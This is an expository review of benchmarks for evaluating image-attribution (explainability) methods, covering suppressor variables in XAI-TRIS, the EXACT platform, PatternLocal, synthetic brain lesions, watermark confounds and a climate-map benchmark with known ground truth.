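Smoothing creates suppressors because each smoothed value is an average over its surroundings. In a row of independent noise values n1, n2, n3 and so on, averaging each value with its two neighbours turns pixel 5 into (n4 + n5 + n6)/3 and pixel 6 into (n5 + n6 + n7)/3. They share two of their three terms, so their correlation is 2/3. If the shape covers pixel 5 but not pixel 6, pixel 6 contains no signal, yet a model can use it to estimate the noise in pixel 5.

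The filter in *XAI-TRIS* correlates noise over much longer distances. Away from the image borders, the noise in two pixels a distance r apart has correlation exp(−r²/400), which is 0.91 at 6 pixels and 0.37 at 20. If one pixel is inside the shape and another is 6 pixels away, outside it, subtracting 0.91 times the outer pixel from the inner one removes 84% of the noise variance and none of the signal.

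Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on every dataset, and logistic regression on the linear task. For each task and background, they tried 20 signal weights and looked for one at which the average accuracy reached at least 80%. The table shows the weights they chose and the range of accuracies across the models:

| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | ImageNet |
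|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 (88–90%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.10 (86–94%) |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 (86–100%) | 0.04 (89–99%) | 0.30 (91%) |
| Moved and rotated | 0.575 (89–100%) | 0.375 (99.5–100%) | 0.60 (92–100%) |
| XOR | 0.10 (100%) | 0.10 (100%) | 0.20 (100%) |

The linear task shows that the models exploit the correlations. With white noise, the signal weight determines the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which is about 92% at a weight of 0.03 and 82% at 0.02. With smoothed noise, all three models were almost perfectly accurate at 0.02, which is possible only if they use neighbouring pixels to cancel noise.

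This doesn't prove that they use pixels outside the mask. The outermost pixels of the blurred rim count as relevant even though they contain only a small fraction of the signal, so a model could cancel much of the noise by comparing the middle of the shape with its rim.

### Sixteen methods and three architectures

Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients, several versions of SHAP, and PatternNet. They scored the methods only on test images that every suitable model had classified correctly.

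Relevance mass accuracy was at most about 0.5 in many cases. For comparison, an evenly spread attribution would score about 0.13 in the tasks with fixed positions and 0.02 in those with smaller, moving shapes, or somewhat more if we count the rims. Only four averages exceeded 0.8, all for the convolutional network on moved and rotated shapes. LRP did so on white noise and on photographs, and Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP did so on white noise.

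The score based on the earth mover's distance is harder to interpret. Random attributions already get about 0.875 in the tasks with fixed positions and 0.7 in those with moving shapes, which leaves little room for differences between methods.

LIME failed on every dataset. The pattern-based methods PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, where both shapes are always in the same places. They did much worse when the shapes moved.

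The quality of the attributions also depended on the network's architecture. The convolutional network's attributions were better for moving shapes, while the fully connected network's were better in the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues warn that someone choosing between two equally accurate networks may not realise how different their explanations will be.

In most cases, scores were lower and more variable on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest in mass accuracy for moved and rotated shapes. On smoothed noise, the heatmaps for logistic regression and the fully connected network often had "halos" of importance just outside the shape. Clark and colleagues attribute both the drop and the halos to suppressors.

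### Why an edge filter can win

Clark and colleagues also scored four maps that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. The Laplace filter compares each pixel with its surroundings, for example by multiplying the pixel by four and subtracting its four direct neighbours. On smoothed noise, it beat nearly all attribution methods in the XOR and moving-shape tasks. Clark and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that popular methods often can't significantly outperform such baselines.

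The same correlations that create the suppressors also help the filter remove the noise. Neighbouring pixels of smoothed noise are almost equal, so subtracting one from another cancels nearly all of the noise. The remaining noise is about 300 times weaker than it would be if the filter were applied to white noise of the same strength, while the edges of the shape remain.

This also explains why the filter did well in only some tasks. From the signal weights, one can estimate that on smoothed noise a moving shape is about five noise standard deviations above the background, while the XOR shapes differ from it by about 0.3 and the shapes in the linear task by less than 0.1. After filtering, the edges of the moving shapes should stand out strongly and those of the XOR shapes moderately, but the edges in the linear task should be fainter than the remaining noise.

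Clark and colleagues argue that an attribution method should beat these baselines to justify its use. This is fair if the goal is to find the shape. But the filter returns the same map for every network, even an untrained one, so its high score also shows that a map can do well on this benchmark without describing the model. The attribution methods may themselves respond mainly to visible edges, a rival explanation that Clark and colleagues took up in 2026.

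### How much of the drop is suppression?

Both the correlation and the signal weights changed between white and smoothed noise, so the drop in scores is not good evidence for the effect of correlation. In the multiplicative task, the weight for white noise is 16 times that for smoothed noise.

For moving shapes, the change from 0.575 to 0.375 makes the shape stand out by about 5 noise standard deviations instead of 11. This matters for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which multiply by the pixel value when the baseline is zero. By a rough calculation, using the image itself as the attribution would give a mass accuracy of about 0.2 on white noise and 0.1 on smoothed noise, because the shape is fainter. No model is involved in this calculation, so suppression can't explain the difference. Moving shapes show the clearest drop of any dataset, but the fainter shape is an obvious second cause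 of it.

Clark and colleagues say that the high signal weights made the moving shapes unrealistically visible, and that one could instead use the same weight for all tasks and backgrounds. XOR already uses the same weight, 0.1, for both kinds of noise, which makes it the cleanest comparison in the benchmark.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen ran a more controlled experiment in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). They fixed the signal weight at 0.2 in a small XOR dataset and mixed the two kinds of noise in different proportions, from purely white to purely smoothed. As the share of smoothed noise grew, every method except their own, PatternLocal, got worse. The correlation therefore lowers the scores even when the signal weight stays the same. It is safest to compare only the purely white and purely smoothed cases, because mixing two independent noises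 in equal parts halves the variance unless the result is rescaled.

Correlated pixels outside the shape act as suppressors only if the network uses them. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *EXACT* that, by evaluating the explanations, they see that models use suppressors. This is circular if the same explanations are under test, because an attribution outside the mask could come from the model or from a fault in the method.

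The halos for logistic regression are better evidence. This model's gradient is its weights, so a halo in the gradient shows that the model uses those pixels. With white noise, the best linear model needs no weight there.

For the nonlinear networks, one could keep the pixels inside the mask, draw new noise outside it and measure how far accuracy falls. Even this test would need care, because the new noise would create a visible seam around the shape, and the network never saw such seams in training.

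### Do photographs make the benchmark realistic?

In *EXACT*, Clark and colleagues write that the ImageNet backgrounds help relate the results to the real world, because photographs contain varied, complex structures. But in *XAI-TRIS* they had asked more specifically for realistic correlations between the object and the background.

The photographs partly meet this demand. The shapes in *XAI-TRIS* are translucent, whereas a dog pasted into a BAM image completely hides the scene behind it. A pixel inside an added shape equals α times the shape plus (1 − α) times the photograph. If the shape lies on a blue sky, a model can estimate the sky's contribution from the surrounding pixels and subtract it. Those surrounding pixels are suppressors, and their correlations with the pixels under the shape come from a real photograph instead of a filter.

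The shape's position and signal strength, however, don't depend on the photograph, and the shape casts no shadow. A T is brighter than its background by the same amount on a dark street as on snow. In a real photograph, lighting would affect how the object looks, and the object would hide the background instead of being added to it.

The multiplicative task is closer to the lighting example. The shape acts like tinted glass laid over the photograph, and a model can estimate the tint by comparing the tinted pixels with the untinted ones next to them. This is mathematically similar to comparing an object with a wall under the same light. But here the photograph plays the role of the light, and its edges and textures make it much less predictable than daylight on a wall.

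As with the shapes on "Where's Waldo?" scenes, combining shapes and photographs at random keeps the mask valid but leaves out any relationship between an object and its usual surroundings. The photographs also required larger signal weights than smoothed noise in every task, so comparing these two backgrounds has the same problem as comparing white and smoothed noise.

### EXACT: a platform with hidden test images

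A published benchmark covers only the attribution methods that its makers chose to include. The *EXACT* platform is meant to let other researchers add theirs. Clark and colleagues describe a prototype website on which each dataset is a separate challenge:

1. A participant downloads the training and validation images, a trained model and a template for the code.
2. The participant writes a method that takes the model and some images as input and returns a heatmap for each image.
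3. The platform runs the uploaded code in an isolated environment on test images that the participant has not seen.
4. It compares the heatmaps with the hidden masks and puts the scores on a leaderboard, next to earlier results for popular methods.

Everyone receives the same model because a model's accuracy can affect the three scores: precision, relevance mass accuracy and one based on the earth mover's distance.

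When Clark and colleagues described the prototype, they had tested it only on *XAI-TRIS*. They planned to add brain scans with artificial lesions and the linear benchmark of Wilming and colleagues, which lets researchers specify the suppressors exactly. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, was to host the platform.

Participants could game the benchmark even with the masks hidden. In the linear, multiplicative and XOR tasks, the mask is the same for every image, and anyone can reconstruct it from the published description. Code that always returned this mask would get perfect precision and mass accuracy without using the model. For moving shapes, a participant could train a separate network to find tetrominoes. The organisers could catch such entries by also running them on a network with random weights and checking whether the heatmaps change.

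### PatternLocal: from local weights to a local pattern

For a linear model, one can remove suppressors by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, which gives the activation pattern. A nonlinear model has no single set of weights. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore apply the same conversion to a linear approximation of the model near one image. PatternLocal works as follows:

1. Choose the features to explain. They may be individual pixels, small regions (superpixels) or a compressed version of the image.
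2. Use LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method to fit a linear surrogate to the model near the image in question. Call its weights w.
3. Take the training images and give more weight to those that are similar to this image.
4. For each of these images, compute the surrogate's output, ỹ = wᵀh, where h contains the image's features.
5. Calculate how strongly each feature varies with ỹ across these images.

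With one common form of regularisation, the score of feature j is

a_j = Cov(h_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a positive number that stabilises the estimate when there are few similar images. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task, not the model.

They illustrate the method with a small XOR problem. Let s1 and s2 be independent signals and d an independent disturbance, and let

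x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d.

The class depends on the sign of s1·s2, and a model can compute this product as (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3), where x3 is the suppressor. The gradient of the product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). At s1 = 1 and s2 = −2 it is (−2, 1, 3), so the suppressor has the largest weight. If all three sources have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the features' covariance matrix gives (−2, 1, 0), which gives the suppressor a weight of zero.

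Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any local neighbourhood that treats all directions equally, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when the data are restricted to a neighbourhood. If the closeness weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the result is proportional to (−0.75, 0.25, 0.5), and the suppressor still receives a third of the attribution. With a standard deviation of 10, it receives only about 1%. In a very small neighbourhood, the closeness weights mostly determine the covariances, and PatternLocal returns almost the same weights as the surrogate. The user therefore has to choose a neighbourhood small enough to be local but large enough to reveal the noise correlations.

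### What PatternLocal gains

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, XOR and moving-shape tasks from *XAI-TRIS*. For the fully connected network, they report that PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on XOR and moving shapes. On moving shapes with smoothed noise, however, it did no better than the edge filters, and sometimes worse. They attribute this to the tetrominoes' sharp outlines, which suit an edge filter.

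Part of the gain may come from tuning. For each dataset, Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 settings of PatternLocal and kept the one whose heatmaps best matched the ground-truth masks of the validation images. They tuned LIME and Integrated Gradients in the same way, but PatternLocal had more settings to adjust, and the gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation had none. This kind of tuning isn't possible on real data, which has no ground-truth masks.

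The example heatmaps also improve most clearly on white noise, where there are no suppressors to remove. The covariance matrix probably explains this. In the XOR images with white noise and a signal weight of 0.2, the data vary about 130 times as much along the pattern of each shape as in any direction without signal. If the neighbourhood is wide, PatternLocal magnifies any resemblance between the surrogate's weights and a shape by the same factor. By a rough calculation, even random weights would put about half of the attribution on the shapes, which cover an eighth of the image if their rims are excluded. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that PatternLocal describes the network faithfully. Running PatternLocal with randomised surrogate weights would show how much of its score comes from the data alone.

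The method's stable scores in the experiment with mixed noise are better evidence that it removes suppressors, since the other methods got worse as the correlated share of the noise grew. That experiment still doesn't separate the network's contribution from the training data's.

Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues scored complete heatmaps first and then only the parts with an importance above 0.9 on a scale up to 1. In the table, lower is better for both the earth mover's distance and the false-positive attribution:

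| Method | Distance, complete | False positives, complete | Distance, above 0.9 | False positives, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On complete heatmaps, PatternLocal did slightly better than LIME but worse than Integrated Gradients and even the Laplace filter. With the threshold, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but Integrated Gradients still had fewer false positives on average. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the threshold more realistic because people often look only at the most important regions. They add that Integrated Gradients' results varied greatly between scans, and that its few strongest attributions were in the right place only about half the time.

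The threshold may also favour PatternLocal on the distance score. PatternLocal marks whole superpixels, on average about 2.5 per scan, while Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels and may have only a few above 0.9. Each scan contains three to five lesions, so a few pixels will be far from some of them even if all of those pixels lie on lesions.

Besides the model and the image, PatternLocal also needs representative training data with enough similar examples, which may be unavailable if the data are private or scarce. The examples must be aligned, because the method compares the same pixel or region across images. Brain scans in a standard position meet this requirement. In holiday photographs, the same pixel may show a face in one picture and a tree in the next, so its covariance with the model's output has no clear meaning.

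## Real backgrounds with an inserted feature: brain lesions and watermarks

Brain scans and ordinary photographs contain correlations that nobody designed. A researcher who inserts a feature into these images still knows which pixels changed and can decide whether the feature predicts the class. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, inserted artificial lesions whose shape determines the class. Clark and colleagues, in *Feature salience* (2026), overlaid a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs and varied whether it predicted the class. The watermark results also raise doubts about what a high score on the lesion benchmark means.

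### Round and irregular lesions

Oliveira and colleagues used slices from MRI scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37, which came from the Human Connectome Project. They designed the lesions to resemble white matter hyperintensities, which are associated with ageing and dementia. They made them as follows:

1. Generate an image of random noise and smooth it slightly, so that neighbouring pixels form blobs.
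2. Turn the result into pure black and white with an automatically chosen threshold.
3. Shave pixels off the edges of the blobs, which makes some of them more ragged.
4. Keep only the blobs that are very round or very irregular.
5. Add a margin of two pixels and blur the edge.

A blob's roundness is its area A divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter p. This ratio, 4πA/p², is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.38 for a strip six times as long as it is wide. Round lesions must have a ratio above 0.8 and irregular ones a ratio below 0.4.

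Each slice contains three to five lesions of one kind at random places in the brain, and the network has to identify the kind. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between kinds has no direct medical meaning. Telling healthy brains from damaged ones would be a more natural task, but it is hard to say which pixels of a healthy scan a correct attribution should highlight.

The paper describes the blending as multiplying the lesions with the scan. Since the lesions are whiter than the tissue, the multiplication presumably applies to inverted brightness values, as in the later watermark study. A lesion at the published strength of 0.5 would then change a pixel of brightness b to 0.5 + 0.5b. Two tissue pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.6 would become 0.6 and 0.8, so the tissue's structure would remain visible at half the contrast.

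This makes the surrounding tissue a potential suppressor, like the photograph around a translucent shape in *XAI-TRIS*. Oliveira and colleagues say their design produces suppressors "to a certain extent", but they didn't measure how much the networks use them. The correlations between neighbouring pixels come from real brains, so they are more realistic than those in smoothed noise. The lesions' positions are less realistic, because they don't depend on the type of tissue.

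### Pre-training on photographs or on brain scans

Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly take a network already trained on another task and retrain part of it. Oliveira and colleagues asked whether the choice of first task affects the heatmaps. They used VGG-16, a standard image network with five blocks of convolutional layers. One version had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other to distinguish women's brain scans from men's.

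They then trained both versions to classify lesions, using scans of other people. They retrained from one to all five blocks, starting at the input, and froze the rest. For each combination they trained 15 networks and kept the most accurate. They applied seven attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Deconvolution (another name for Deconvnet), and measured precision among the top k pixels, where k is the number of lesion pixels. All comparisons use the same 2,371 test images, which every network had classified correctly.

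Accuracy exceeded 90% except when only one block was retrained. The ImageNet versions were more accurate, but their heatmaps were often worse:

- When only one or two blocks were retrained, ImageNet pre-training gave worse heatmaps for every method.
- Deconvolution did much worse after ImageNet pre-training, and its heatmaps often showed a regular grid over the whole brain. Guided Backpropagation also suffered, but less.
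- Heatmaps generally improved as more blocks were retrained, though for some methods the improvement stopped or slightly reversed at four blocks.

More accurate networks also tended to have better heatmaps. When Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, those pre-trained on brain scans had better heatmaps for every method. Even so, the quality ranged from very good to very poor between individual images. The precision scores appear only in plots.

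They conclude that the results challenge the common view that a network's first layers learn general features that transfer between kinds of image. But if retraining begins at the input, as the paper describes, the first layers could change in every experiment. The heatmaps were worst when the later layers stayed frozen, which suggests that the later layers transfer badly.

### One lesion is enough

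All the lesions in a slice are of the same kind, so a network can classify the slice from just one of them. Oliveira and colleagues observe that the heatmaps generally miss some of the lesions and treat this as a shortcoming, but the network may not be using the lesions that the heatmaps miss.

If a network uses only one of four equally large lesions, a perfect heatmap has a precision of about 0.25. Relevance mass accuracy, which the same group preferred in *XAI-TRIS*, would not penalise this heatmap. A network may also recognise a lesion's shape from its outline alone, which would further lower the precision of an accurate heatmap.

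This complicates the comparison between the two kinds of pre-training. Networks pre-trained on brain scans may have better heatmaps because the attribution methods describe them more accurately, or because they use more of the lesions. One could distinguish between these explanations by removing one lesion at a time and recording the change in output, as Hesse and colleagues did with the parts of birds. (PatternLocal's mixed results on these scans, reported in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, are open to the same objection when the score depends on covering every lesion.)

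### The watermark on the horses

The watermark study tests a belief that goes back to a widely cited discovery in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). That paper compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small patches and feeds them to a linear classifier. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

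On a photograph of a horse and rider, the LRP heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse, while the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, report that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

They also tested the finding without heatmaps. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

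Lapuschkin and colleagues searched a whole dataset by automatically grouping similar heatmaps. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted the hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The method also exposed the neural network's reliance on plain blue borders to recognise aeroplanes. Many aeroplane pictures had blue sky at the edges, and the software had extended the sky to make the pictures square. The network's output changed strongly when the borders were filled in differently.

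### The same watermark with and without meaning

Clark and colleagues point out that the horse example lacks a control. LRP highlighted a watermark that predicted the class, but it might also have highlighted a watermark that predicted nothing. To find out, they took 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and created three training sets:

- In the *confounded* set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark.
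- In the *balanced* set, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- In the third set, no image has it.

The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with text near the top of the image. It covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%. For each of five divisions of the data into training and test images, they trained five networks per training set. The table shows how well these networks distinguished cats from dogs, measured by AUROC:

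| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded network's AUROC fell by 0.13 on balanced images, so it must have used the watermark. It did better on images without watermarks than on balanced ones because AUROC depends only on how the network orders the images. The order changes less when every image lacks the watermark than when the images are balanced, where the watermark makes half of the cats look more like dogs.

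Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same 1,440 test images, once with the watermark and once without. They measured each pixel's importance as the absolute value of its attribution, and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's area gets the same average importance as the rest of the image, and a ratio of 2 means the watermark, with 12% of the pixels, gets 24% of the importance.

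They compared five hypotheses about what raises this ratio:

- *Informativeness:* the network learned that the watermark predicts the class. The ratio should be clearly highest for the confounded network. It should also be high on images without the watermark, because a missing watermark is just as informative.
- *Suppression:* the network learned to subtract the watermark from the pixels beneath it. The ratio should be much higher for the balanced network than for the one trained without watermarks.
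- *Novelty:* the watermark is unfamiliar. Only the network trained without watermarks should highlight it.
- *Salience:* the watermark stands out in the image. The ratio should rise whenever it is visible, whatever the network has learned.
- *None of these*, or several together.

The ratios below are for cat images. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains across all images. Gradient SHAP is the gradient-based version of SHAP, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of LRP that use different rules to divide relevance.

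| Method | Ratio, confounded network | Ratio, balanced network | Ratio, trained without watermarks | R², watermark visible or not | R², confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
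| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Without the watermark, the same area has a ratio between 0.99 and 1.24. A Laplace edge filter, which does not use the network, has a ratio of 1.79 with the watermark, and the image's brightness has a ratio of 1.40. Moving the watermark to a random position in each image gave similar results.

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main driver. Whether the watermark was visible explained at least 45% of the variation, while its link to the class explained at most 3%. They say they can't completely rule out informativeness and novelty as contributing factors.

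### Does the network really matter so little?

The 3% figure understates the effect of training because Clark and colleagues computed it from test images with and without the watermark together. The training sets hardly affect the ratio on images without the watermark, and the ratio differs greatly between the two kinds of image, which adds variation that training cannot explain. For watermarked images alone, the watermark's link to the class explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, depending on the method, as estimated from the published averages and standard errors.

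Even so, this would be of little use to someone looking for faults in a network. LRP-αβ gives the watermark about 26% of the importance in the confounded network and 21% in the balanced one. A developer usually has only one network and can't tell from a single heatmap which of the two it resembles.

The network trained without watermarks provides weaker evidence for salience. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images without watermarks, 0.87 on balanced images and 0.85 when mostly dogs had the watermark. The decline suggests that the unfamiliar watermark shifted the network's output towards "cat". If so, an attribution method should highlight the watermark under a model-based definition, even though the network never learned anything about it.

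The balanced network provides stronger evidence, because its AUROC was almost the same with and without watermarks, yet every method gave the watermark more than its share of importance. Some of that importance may still be correct, because the network may use the watermark as a suppressor.

### Brightness is part of the formula

Clark and colleagues also tested lightness, an attribute that affects the whole image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and split each image into hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a third set, all images had the same distribution of lightness.

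The confounded network's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images, which shows that it relied heavily on lightness. But the share of importance that the attribution methods gave to the lightness channel depended mainly on the test image. With four of the five methods, the share was higher for brighter images, whichever set the network was trained on.

This follows largely from how these methods work. All four multiply by the input values, measured from a baseline of zero where the method needs one. If a linear model gives lightness a fixed weight, the contribution of lightness doubles when lightness rises from 0.33 to 0.67, the average values of the darkened and brightened images. The contribution describes the model correctly, but we can't tell from it whether lightness predicts the class.

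The exception was Deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the network without multiplying the result by the pixel values. For the balanced network and the one trained on unaltered lightness, its scores hardly depended on the brightness of the image. For the confounded network, they rose slightly on both darkened and brightened images. Clark and colleagues describe this as the desired behaviour. This result doesn't make Deconvolution reliable in general, because it did poorly on the brain scans and, on the watermarks, separated confounded from balanced networks no better than the other methods did.

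A further experiment reversed the brightness encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks on the re-encoded images. The images look the same when displayed, and their edges are just as sharp. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was visible, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution still gave it more importance when the watermark was visible.

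Clark and colleagues infer that raw brightness matters more than edges for most of the methods. "Salience" is then a misleading name for the cause, because visibility can't explain why the watermark's importance rises with one encoding and falls with the other. The watermark is equally visible in both, but its distance from the baseline changes. A zero baseline is black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline in the first and close to it in the second. The grey floor of CLEVR-XAI and the dark background in *AttributionLab* had a similar effect on Integrated Gradients.

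### Signs, methods and small networks

Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discarded the signs that might distinguish the confounded network from the balanced one. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" and against "cat" in the confounded network, but should favour neither class consistently in the balanced one. Suppose four watermark pixels have attributions of +2, +2, +2 and +2 in one network and +2, −2, +2 and −2 in the other. The absolute values sum to 8 in both networks, but the signed values sum to 8 in the first and 0 in the second.

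Lapuschkin and colleagues did use the signs, and their heatmaps showed positive relevance on the copyright tag, which means evidence for "horse". Anyone repeating the watermark study could add up the signed attributions over the watermark and check whether the total separates the two networks. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance regardless of class, which is how many people read heatmaps, so their result applies to that way of reading them.

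The choice of methods also limits the conclusion. Four of the five depend directly on the input values. The study leaves out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME and any method that covers parts of the image and observes the effect. It also used the methods' default settings. The paper cites a 2023 proposal by Pahde and others, including the LRP developers Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, to tune such settings. Clark and colleagues reject this because tuning requires images in which someone has already marked the right answer, and would favour features that people already know about.

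All the networks in the study are small, with three convolutional layers and no pre-training. The paper says its results are comparable to the 2019 work because the architectures are very similar and some of the LRP settings are identical. But in the 2019 work, the classifier that relied on the copyright tag was the Fisher vector classifier, not the neural network. The neural network was pre-trained on ImageNet, and LRP did not highlight the tag for it.

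That comparison is also evidence against salience as a general explanation. Both classifiers received the same photograph, so the tag was equally visible, but only one heatmap highlighted it. The evidence is limited because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The plain borders on the aeroplane pictures are another counterexample, since they had hardly any structure to attract attention.

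CLEVR-XAI provides more systematic evidence. All the objects in its scenes stand out from the floor, so their visibility can't explain why LRP favoured the one the question was about. However, Arras and colleagues had tuned LRP, and each question was about a different object. In the watermark study, the visible object stayed the same, and LRP would have had to show whether a network had learned to associate it with a class.

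The 2019 finding doesn't depend on this dispute, because removing and adding the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction. The watermark study shows why these extra tests are necessary.

### Bright lesions as an easy target

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions may inflate scores because the lesions stand out. The lesion scans seem especially prone to this because Oliveira and colleagues limited the brightness of the original scans to 0.7. If the blending works as described above, a lesion at full strength on tissue brighter than 0.4 is brighter than anything in the unaltered scan. They also used an all-black baseline, which favours bright pixels, for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP.

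The brain lesion study compared the attribution methods with the Laplace and Sobel edge filters and with heatmaps from an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful control because it shows how well a method can find the lesions without any learning, and the watermark study lacks one. But the comparison doesn't include the brightness of the scan, which would be the most direct test of whether a method finds lesions just because they are bright.

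Brightness can't explain all of the lesion results. The two kinds of pre-training led to different heatmaps for the same scans, so what the network had learned clearly mattered. But brightness could still have raised the scores of both sets of heatmaps. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the inserted feature matches the brightness and contrast of its surroundings. Making the lesions darker than the surrounding tissue in half of the images would be a simple start, because a method that only favours bright pixels would miss those lesions.

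## Climate maps with correlations measured from observations

The brain scans and pet photographs contain natural correlations, but only the inserted lesion or watermark has a known role. A benchmark from climate science combines observed correlations with a known contribution for every input feature. Its inputs imitate maps of sea surface temperature, whose cells are strongly correlated because a warm patch of ocean usually covers many neighbouring cells and distant regions can vary together.

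Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, divided the ocean into 458 cells of 10 by 10 degrees. Each cell holds an anomaly, the difference between the month's temperature and the usual value for that season. They used monthly observations to measure the correlation between every pair of cells, then drew a million artificial maps from a normal distribution with these correlations. Each pair of cells has its own correlation, whereas the main XAI-Bench datasets use one value for all pairs.

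The target stands for the climate of some region, and is a sum with one term per cell:

F(x) = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + … + C458(x458).

Each function C is piecewise linear, made up of straight segments with different slopes. It has five break points, one of them always at zero, and C(0) = 0. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the slopes at random but gave them the same spatial correlations as the temperatures, so neighbouring cells have similar functions. A warm anomaly can have a stronger effect than an equally large cold one. Real climate has such asymmetries, for example between El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific.

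The target is a sum of one function per cell, so each cell's true contribution is the value of its function relative to a baseline map where every anomaly is zero.

### An example with three cells

Suppose the ocean has only three cells:

- Cell A has slope 2 between 0 and 1, and slope −1 above 1. Its anomaly is 1.5, so it contributes 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- Cell B has slope −1 below zero. Its anomaly is −2, so it contributes 2.
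- Cell C has slope 1 everywhere. Its anomaly is −1, so it contributes −1.

The target is 2.5. If a network has learned this function exactly, the methods return the following values. The last column is the correlation with the true contributions across the cells, the score Mamalakis and colleagues use.

| | A | B | C | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
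| Gradient | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Input × Gradient gets cell A wrong because it uses only the slope of the last segment. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1.5. The slope is 2 for the first two thirds of the path and −1 for the rest, so the average is 1 and the contribution is 1.5. Occlusion with zeros removes exactly one cell's term from the sum. For any target of this form, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with zeros therefore give correct attributions if the network reproduces the target exactly, however strongly the cells are correlated.

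### Which methods matched the truth

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the target's variance (R²), compared with 65% for linear regression. They then applied eight attribution methods to the network.

Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of LRP each averaged a correlation of about 0.8 with the ground truth. Input × Gradient did no worse than Integrated Gradients, so errors like the one in cell A apparently mattered little on the trained network. The gradient and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero. Mamalakis and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, because both methods measure slopes instead of contributions.

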